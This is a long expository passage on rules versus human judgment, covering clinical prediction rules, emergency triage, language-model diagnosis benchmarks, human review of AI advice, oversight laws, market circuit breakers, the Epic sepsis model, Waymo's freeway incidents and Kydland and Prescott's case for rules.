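Accuracy is useful only if it changes what happens to patients. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, found 27 randomized trials that compared care with and without a diagnostic rule. The trials covered 14 conditions, and in most of them the main outcome was a decision by the doctor, such as whether to order a test:

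- For sore throats, rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 14 percent across five trials. One trial also found that patients had milder symptoms.
- For chest pain, single trials found more early discharges, fewer heart tests and fewer hospital stays.
- For suspected pneumonia, three trials found less antibiotic use with no sign of harm.
- For suspected appendicitis, one trial found no change in the number of burst appendixes. Five trials together suggested fewer unnecessary operations, but that result could be due to chance.
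- For feverish children who might have a serious infection, three trials found no improvement in care.

Rules can reduce unnecessary treatment, but there is little direct evidence that they make patients healthier. Few trials measured patients' health, and most trials had an unclear or high risk of bias on at least half of the criteria the reviewers checked. Cutting antibiotics or x-rays without harming anyone is still a benefit. Doctors could overrule the recommendation in most of the trials, so we can infer little from the results about what would happen if doctors had to follow it.

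The trials also show why comparisons of accuracy can mislead. The Ottawa Ankle Rules specify which injured ankles need an x-ray. In a study of 647 patients, doctors and the rules both found 98 percent of the fractures, but the doctors would have spared 62 percent of patients an x-ray and the rules only 24 percent. Yet the rules reduced x-rays in a randomized trial in France, where doctors using them x-rayed 79 percent of patients and doctors working without them x-rayed 99.6 percent.

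This is probably because doctors in the accuracy study knew that everyone would have an x-ray anyway, so they could say that an ankle was not broken without risk to the patient or themselves. In practice, a doctor who skips the x-ray is responsible if she is wrong. The rule may have helped the French doctors more by giving them a defensible reason to act on their judgment than by improving it. Albright gave a similar explanation for the behavior of Kentucky's bail judges.

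### Sorting patients in the waiting room

Before a doctor sees an emergency patient, a nurse decides how long the patient can safely wait. This is triage, and most hospitals use a standard scale for it. The Emergency Severity Index, which is common in the United States, has five levels. The nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need an immediate intervention to stay alive? If so, the patient is level 1.
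2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient need? Someone who needs none is level 5, and someone who needs one is level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are the heart rate, breathing or oxygen level dangerous? If they are, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise the patient is level 3.

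The Manchester system, widely used in Europe, starts from the patient's complaint. The nurse follows a flowchart for that complaint and stops at the first serious sign the patient has. Each of the five levels has a color and a target time for seeing a doctor, from immediately to within four hours.

These scales fix the order of the questions in advance, but they leave much to the nurse's clinical judgment, including whether a situation is "high-risk" and how many tests a doctor will order. Two nurses can follow the Emergency Severity Index correctly and still assign the same patient to different levels.

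Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage*, checked the triage levels nurses assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in northern California, using the care each patient later received to determine the right level. Nurses had put 32.2 percent of patients in the wrong level. They rated 28.9 percent as more urgent than they were and 3.3 percent as less urgent. They gave a high priority to 65.9 percent of the patients who turned out to be seriously ill.

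The imbalance between the two mistakes is at least partly deliberate. Leaving a seriously ill patient in the waiting room can be fatal, while rating someone too highly usually just makes other people wait longer. But nurses also seem to have had trouble ranking patients, because a third of the seriously ill did not get high priority even though nurses overrated so many others. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since the nurse had only a few minutes with each patient, whereas the researchers knew how the visit had ended.

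### Language models and simulated patients

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published in *Science* in April. They tested a reasoning model from OpenAI on several tasks, including real cases from an emergency department. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at deciding how to manage patients' care. In one case, it raised the possibility from the records that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, had led to inflammation of the heart, and this proved correct.

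This result is more impressive than a gain of a few points of AUC, because the model had to produce a diagnosis without a short list to choose from. Meehl had excluded such open-ended problems from his claims for formulas. However, the study tested diagnosis and management rather than triage. A nurse can prioritize a patient correctly without knowing what is wrong, and a correct diagnosis may come too late to help someone who has already waited for hours.

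Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, also chooses which questions to ask, by simulating a discussion among a panel of clinical experts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test Microsoft designed for it, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system being tested begins with little information and must ask about symptoms, order tests and decide when to give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the details of the case and reveals a finding only when asked.

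Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026 and added a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

| | Complex cases (% correct) | Emergency cases (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83 | 80 |
| Physicians | 36 with reference materials, 22 without | 47 |

The emergency cases matter more for this comparison because general physicians rarely see the rare diseases featured in medical journals and would send such patients to a specialist. The physicians did better on the emergency cases, which were more typical, but the AI system was still ahead by 33 percentage points.

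The system's investigations cost less than the physicians', according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), so it was not simply ordering every available test. EconoTimes reports that a version designed to save money still solved 81 percent of the complex cases. The costs are estimated prices for simulated tests, so a hospital's real savings could be quite different.

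Dominic King, who heads Microsoft's health unit, contrasted the test with older multiple-choice exams, saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Asking for one finding at a time is closer to real practice, but a simulated case differs from a patient on a ward in several ways.

In the simulation, if the AI system asks about the patient's skin, the Gatekeeper can report that it is cold and sweaty only because a doctor or nurse once noticed this and wrote it down. On a ward, a patient may forget a symptom or be too confused to describe it. The heart attack study shows how much can depend on whether a triage nurse notices the sweating and mentions it. Meehl's distinction between gathering facts and combining them still applies, and the simulation mostly tests combining them and knowing what to ask for.

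The simulated cases also end with a diagnosis, and the simulation did not measure treatment or patients' health. A real patient's condition can change while the doctor waits for a result and looks after other patients. The doctor has to decide what to do before being certain, and a wrong treatment can do harm even if the final diagnosis is correct. The simulation also compared the system with physicians working alone, whereas a hospital doctor can ask a colleague or call in a specialist.

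None of these differences gives a clear reason to expect physicians to close a 33-point gap. Some, such as being able to examine the patient, could help them, while fatigue and interruptions would hurt them. Only a study with real patients can show how large the gap is in practice. Microsoft plans one with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. KSL reports that the study will test how well the system can triage people in emergency waiting rooms.

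## Does a human reviewer improve an automated decision?

AI systems can beat physicians at diagnosing simulated patients, but few hospitals would let one treat real patients unsupervised. More often, a person reviews the system's answer before making the final decision. A reviewer can catch the system's mistakes but can also overrule its correct answers. In experiments where the system was more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer made the final decisions less accurate on average.

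### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

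The team converted 370 results to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The 0.64 average is probably too high, because the team found signs that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to be published. The −0.23 average may be slightly too negative, because the team used the scores themselves to identify the better of the two, and the higher scorer in any one experiment may have been a little lucky.

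The overall average also hides two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 above people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the AI was equally accurate at two tasks but people were much better at one of them:

| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | People with AI (%) |
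|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. People who were right about only 55 percent of the hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they had little basis for spotting the AI's errors. This fits the formal conditions described earlier, which require a person's overrides to be right more often than wrong.

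The losses came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing text or making an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but with only 34 results this could be chance. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident the AI was, made no reliable difference.

### Stronger systems and reviewers who get feedback

These experiments ended before most of today's AI systems existed, but later work has found much the same problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only conventional references scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional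 references. Microsoft's 2026 comparison did not test physicians working with its system, so it can't show whether reviewers have become better at using a strong AI.

People may also resist an accurate system most when its confidence is highest. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written statements were truthful. Participants saw verdicts from a fictitious AI, which the researchers had set to be right either 89 or 54 percent of the time. They followed the more accurate version more, but they departed further from the AI's verdicts as its confidence rose, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their input either made the AI's results worse or had no effect. Participants overrated their ability to detect lies, and they may also have been reluctant to accuse anyone.

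A more hopeful explanation for the poor results is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and did not tell them whether they had been right. Only ten studies did.

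With feedback, the combination of human and AI scored 0.12 above the better of the two, and without it 0.17 below. Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw the AI's explanations. In those cases, the combination scored 0.30 above the better of the two with feedback and 0.31 below without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and feedback may teach people when to doubt it. However, the gains could be due to chance, and no study had assigned feedback at random.

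Karelaia and Hogarth found that learning the outcomes did little to improve people's own predictions. Learning how often an AI is right may be easier, because the reviewer has to track only the reliability of one source rather than the weight of every fact. But many reviewers outside the laboratory don't get this feedback, including bail judges when they jail someone.

### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

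Reviewers can take an accurate system's advice seriously and still become no more accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For some cases the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probability for each condition, or both. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the team measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

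The AI had an AUC of .85 and outperformed 78 percent of the radiologists. Ideally combining the AI's and the radiologists' judgments would have raised the AUC to .88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4 percent.

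The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Extra information cannot hurt, on average, someone who weighs it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues described how they combined it with an equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's answer is if the patient has the condition than if the patient doesn't. An ideal reader would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to her own reading. The team estimated that *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

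Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 20 percent chance of it, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports 40 percent. Compared with the 10 percent starting point, this multiplies the odds by six. There are three ways she could respond:

- If the AI has only reacted to the same shadow, it has told her nothing new, and she should stay at 20 percent.
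- If she treats it as an independent opinion and gives it full weight, she will move to 60 percent.
- If she uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she will move to about 32 percent.

A reader can therefore give the AI about a quarter of the weight an independent opinion would deserve and still change her assessment too much. Underweighting the AI would by itself only waste some of its help, but counting the same evidence twice can move her assessment in the wrong direction. Treating the AI's evidence as independent would have done this in 22.5 percent of readings.

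Agarwal and colleagues then worked out how a hospital should divide the cases if radiologists keep making these mistakes. The AI should decide many cases alone, and radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its answer. For one common finding, radiologists would still take part in 51 percent of cases if missing it was harmful enough. Few cases should go to a radiologist assisted by the AI, although hospitals generally use such tools to assist radiologists.

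The exact division of work between the human and the AI depends on the system. This AI read only the image, so the radiologists' access to clinical history was an advantage. A newer system that also reads the history would reduce that advantage. A hospital could also choose an AI that complements its staff. Moehring points out in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI may help a team more if it uses information the person has not seen, because the person then can't count the same information twice.

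Other research has found that reviewers can trust AI too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

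The form of the advice may explain part of the difference, since Dratsch's readers saw a suggested category and Agarwal's saw probabilities. It probably does not explain the whole difference, because *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people also gave too little weight to AI advice that came without a number. A reader can give an AI's advice too little weight on average and still make bad mistakes by following it on the cases she finds hardest.

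Reviewers also need a reason to check carefully. Gérard Cachon, a Wharton professor who appeared in the same discussion as Moehring, argues that giving them one becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a case properly at $2, and her employer pays her a bonus for each error she finds. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, a $20 bonus makes checking worthwhile, but if it is wrong in one out of 100, the bonus has to be $200. Without such an incentive, a reviewer who expects to find no errors will probably stop checking.

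### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers have tried a similar arrangement, with mixed results. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, such as data entry or call center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked.

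The test helped even though managers were free to ignore it. People hired after its introduction stayed in the job about 25 percent longer, an important gain for firms where the median worker left after 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. They divided each manager's number of exceptions by the largest number possible given the applicants and openings, so that a manager with few green applicants would not appear to override the test unusually often.

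Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, which suggests that they did not make exceptions only when they knew something useful. People hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The benefit of the test was also smaller where exceptions were more common. It was about 25 percent at a location with an average exception rate and about 9 percent at one where the rate was a standard deviation higher.

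These managers might have been worse at hiring in general, so the team also compared individual applicants. Some applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month. Among them, those rated green stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and those rated yellow stayed about 12 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4 percent and could be chance. The managers also did not seem to be giving up longer stays for higher productivity, because workers at six firms with output records showed no sign of being more productive when their managers made more exceptions.

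The main weakness is that the team had no data on job offers. A manager would appear to have made an exception if she hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down. The results held among groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this should happen less often. They may not apply to skilled jobs, where an interview could reveal more. These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they may have had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

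### Child protection workers and a faulty score

Reviewers have done better in child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, for a child's risk of later entering foster care or being reported again. If the foster care score is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

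Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had corrupted the scores. Database queries had been returning zeros for some facts about families, such as whether they had used certain services. Most scores were close to correct, but some were wrong enough to change the recommendation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that workers had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

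The workers could do this without knowing about the fault, because they had heard the caller's account, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. A worker who read about a parent's criminal history would have reason to doubt a low score, even if the software had recorded that history as zero. The radiologists had no such check, because they and the AI were reading the same X-ray. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured agreement with the corrected score, and even a corrected score can be a poor guide to which child is in danger.

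Workers in the same county also narrowed a racial gap. Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between Black and white children in investigation rates, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent (cited in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). The smaller gap does not prove that the workers chose the right children. Reviewers also do not always have this effect, as Kentucky judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

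The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial of 4,681 reported families in another county. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult a score for the risk of foster care. Children in those families had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

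The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when the team could see it. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score instead freed workers from digging through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. The score predicted only the risk, but the workers could also consider whether a visit would help. If a violent adult has just moved in with a child at moderate risk, a visit may help that child much more than another visit would help a child at high risk.

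Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because, for legal and practical reasons, the study could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm made every decision. But the fall in injuries comes directly from the randomized comparison, and few studies of human reviewers have measured an outcome so important to the people affected.

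### When reviewers barely respond to the score

A reviewer might also protect people from arbitrary features of a system. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 with each application. The team built two equally accurate models from slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, and the team randomly chose which model's score officers saw for each of 19,545 applications.

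Applicants were not noticeably more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favorable score, which is reassuring for those who happened to get the lower one. But officers who paid almost no attention to the scores would have produced the same result, and they would have disregarded accurate scores too. Because admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer, we cannot tell from this experiment whether the officers judged carefully or were indifferent to the scores.

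### Laws that require a human reviewer

European law relies heavily on human reviewers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. European regulators have said that a company cannot avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

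Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

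In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and made two criticisms. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors blame bad results on the employee who approved them.

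The experiments with radiologists support the first criticism. Warning radiologists that they may trust an AI too much does not tell them which of its answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The child protection studies show that the criticism does not hold everywhere, but those workers had separate information and real authority. A law that only requires a person to approve each decision does not guarantee that the person will have either.

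One reply to Green is that reviewers have purposes besides improving accuracy. A person who loses a benefit or a job because of an automated decision may want a named official who can explain the decision, hear objections and correct it. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that a reviewer may be worthwhile if she prevents rare but disastrous errors, even if she lowers average accuracy.

This reply is strongest for appeals, because someone who contests a decision can give the reviewer information the system did not have. The reviewer also sees only disputed cases, which should contain more errors than a random sample. However, appeals come after the decision, and they do not help people who do not know they can appeal or cannot face the process.

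The reply is weaker for an employee who approves hundreds of decisions a day. Her signature identifies someone to blame, but she may have had neither the time nor the information to decide differently. A human reviewer also doesn't guarantee that anyone can trace the decision. Riley (2024) found in *Overriding (In)justice* that American pretrial officers sometimes altered the facts that went into a risk score, leaving no record that they had overridden it.

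Before the public reviews an agency's plan to use an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The agency would have to test its reviewers as well as its software. The child protection trial suggests that such testing is feasible, at least where an agency can vary what its staff see and later find out what happened to the people they made decisions about.

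## Systems that act faster than people can judge

An agency can test its human reviewers only if they have time to review decisions, and some automated systems act too fast to allow that. A driverless car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet every second, and a computer checks once a second whether American share prices have fallen far enough to stop trading. A person who tried to consider each case would usually finish too late.

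Someone who wants such systems to run alone can argue that little is lost by removing real-time judgment. The argument has five premises:

1. The rule is at least as accurate as a person on average.
2. A person could not pick out the exceptions in the time available.
3. New cases resemble the ones on which someone tested the rule.
4. The rule pursues the right goal.
5. Someone notices when the rule fails and revises it.

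Decades of comparisons between statistical rules and experts support the claim about average accuracy in many fields, though less clearly in medicine. They are weaker evidence for the other premises, because the researchers gave experts time to think, chose which outcome counted as success, and rarely tracked a rule's performance for years after testing it.

### How much time a person needs

The real alternatives to a system that acts at machine speed are a slower system, in which someone has time to look, or no system at all. A person making instant decisions is seldom a serious option. Sarbin's counselors predicted less accurately than a formula even after interviewing every student, and they would hardly have done better with half a second to decide.

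A stock market circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when share prices fall by a set amount. The United States adopted one in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current version, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day.

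The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the index had fallen 7 percent one second after the market opened on March 16. The stock exchanges' systems halted more than 9,000 securities, but CME, a Chicago futures exchange, had to stop trading by hand after its staff heard the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during the delays. The delays would have been longer if CME's staff had also had to decide whether the fall justified a halt.

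The circuit breaker also slows the system down. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, explains that regulators wanted a pause to "let everybody take a deep breath" and gather information. The rule triggers the halt, which has to happen fast, and traders then have 15 minutes to make less urgent decisions.

A designer can also slow down only some of the cases. Suppose a bank's software approves 10,000 payments a day, 20 of which are frauds that cost $1,000 each. A reviewer who checked every payment would catch half the frauds and save $10,000, but if each delay costs $2, the delays would cost $20,000. If the software holds back only the 500 most suspicious payments, the reviewer has less to check. Those 500 include 16 of the frauds, and the reviewer catches eight, saving $8,000 at a cost of $1,000 in delays. However, this arrangement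 depends on the software to identify the doubtful cases, and a case like that of the professor with the broken leg may not look suspicious.

Designers may call a whole system too fast for human judgment when only part of it is. A driverless car has to brake without waiting for anyone, but road crews usually know about a construction closure well before the car reaches it. Hospital software can issue a warning instantly, but a nurse normally has at least a few minutes to look at the patient.

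### A warning system that did not travel well

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic built a model into its electronic medical records software to warn hospital staff about patients at risk. Epic's own studies at three sites put the model's AUC between .76 and .83. Other researchers then tested it elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three of their studies, which covered 922,754 people, and reported an AUC of .65.

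The model's apparent advantage over random guessing was roughly half as large outside the sites where Epic had tested it. Results also varied widely, and the review estimated that 99.7 percent of this variation came from something other than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests have ranged from .47, slightly worse than random guessing, to .83, as good as Epic had reported. Some of this spread may come from how researchers scored the model. It makes new predictions throughout a patient's stay, but many researchers judge it only once per patient, for example by its highest prediction.

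A hospital could not have known which result to expect without testing the model on its own patients. Each institution therefore has to check for itself whether new cases resemble old ones.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between .82 and .92. This big improvement suggests that the first version failed because of its own flaws rather than a limit on what software can do. But accuracy still varied a lot between institutions, and most warnings were false alarms.

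Even a model that ranks patients well can produce many false alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. If the model gives a warning for 16 of them and for 10 percent of the other 980, it produces 114 warnings, of which 14 percent are correct. A nurse who receives the warnings can check each patient before anyone acts. If the software ordered treatment itself, it would treat about six patients without sepsis for every one who had it.

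### Rules that go out of date

A rule can also fail where it once worked, as the Illinois parole table did when violation rates fell. This happened much faster in South Korea's stock market. Besides a circuit breaker, the market has a milder rule called a sidecar, which briefly suspends computerized program trading when prices move sharply. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports that the sidecar had been triggered 43 times on the main market by late July 2026, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. Share prices often kept falling until the circuit breaker stopped all trading. On November 6 the KOSPI index fell more than 8 percent within minutes of opening, which triggered a 20-minute halt. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that it was the tenth such halt that year.

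Im (2026) points out in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the market had become one of the most volatile in the world, and people had begun to doubt whether the sidecar still worked. Price movements that once signaled an emergency had become fairly common. The rule still operated exactly as written, so a computer log would have shown no fault. To see the problem, someone had to compare how often the rule operated with how often its designers had expected.

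### Waymo's record and the closed freeway

Driverless taxis test all five premises at once, because they replace a human driver who judged each case as it arose. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo compared its driverless taxis with similar human drivers over more than 270 million miles, through June 2026. Its taxis had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injury and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

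An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving, supports the general finding. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. A forecast based only on the Phoenix results would therefore have overestimated the advantage in San Francisco. The streets there may be harder for the software, or the human drivers may be better or slower.

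On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Neither incident caused an injury or a collision. Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides in every market, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

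The safety record and the ban are compatible. Passengers in California had only been able to take freeway trips since November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small share of the 270 million miles. Waymo also changes its software constantly. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove.

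Regulators wanted the cars to respect road closures and police as well as avoid collisions, and a count of injuries doesn't measure all of this. A car that drives through a construction site without touching anyone adds nothing to the count, so a fleet could have a perfect injury record and still endanger road workers. Like the health program that predicted costs instead of illness, it would do very well on one measure while neglecting something that matters.

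Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, corrective changes to the cars and a nationwide pause in freeway rides, which resumed gradually from late July. People had noticed the failure and revised the system, so the last premise appeared to hold, but the department found that cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes.

Automated systems also repeat their mistakes. If one driver in 1,000 misreads a set of cones, the drivers behind her will usually read them correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake. In Burlingame, three of them entered the same closure. The average crash rate is the same for 100 separate errors as for one error repeated 100 times, but the repeated error can do all its damage in one place before anyone reacts.

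If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers extends to freeways, banning the cars will also mean that some people are injured in crashes the cars would have avoided. The available figures don't separate freeway driving, so nobody can say how many. California had to decide without that number and chose to act before a collision occurred.

### Why discretion can defeat its own aims

Economists have a separate argument for fixing rules in advance, which applies even if the decision-maker would judge every case perfectly. Before 1977, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule because, as Fischer (1988) explains, a policymaker could always choose whichever policy seemed best without being bound to it. Advocates of rules therefore based their case on policymakers' limitations. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes one such argument, that well-meaning policymakers with imperfect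 information and tools could make the economy less stable.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that discretion can produce a bad result even when policymakers know the effects of their actions and everyone agrees on the goal. This happens because people predict what policymakers will do and act on those predictions.

One of their examples is a flood plain that would be better left empty. Suppose 100 families would each gain $50,000 by building there instead of elsewhere. A flood would cost each family $200,000, or $20 million in all, and levees to prevent it would cost the government $12 million. Once the houses exist, the government should build the levees, because $12 million prevents $20 million of damage. The families can foresee this, so they build. They gain $5 million, the government spends $12 million, and society is $7 million worse off than if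 the plain had stayed empty.

A law against building there, or a credible promise not to build levees, would have avoided the loss. The government's mistake was to leave itself free to make the best decision later, even though no one's decision was foolish when it was made.

Kydland and Prescott also state when this happens. In a model with two periods, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be what people do in each period, π₂ the government's decision in the second, and *S* the benefit to society. A government that waits until the second period takes *x*₁ as given. One that commits itself beforehand also counts an extra term:

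(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ × ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁).

The first factor measures how much people's early behavior depends on the decision they expect. The second measures how much that behavior matters to society, both directly and through what people do later. If either is zero, discretion does no worse than a rule fixed in advance.

The best-known application is inflation. Kydland and Prescott assume that

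unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

where λ is a positive number and the natural rate is the level of unemployment when people predict inflation correctly. Surprising people with higher inflation therefore lowers unemployment. Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent, λ is 0.5, and society's loss is the square of inflation plus 16 times unemployment. The central bank then faces these outcomes:

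| Inflation people expect (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 80 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 96 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 112 |

If people expect no inflation, the bank does best by creating 4 percent inflation, which reduces the loss from 80 to 64. But people know this, so they expect 4 percent. The bank's best choice is then still 4 percent, because stopping inflation would raise unemployment to 7 percent. The loss is now 96, whereas if the bank had been required to keep prices stable, it would have been 80 with the same unemployment.

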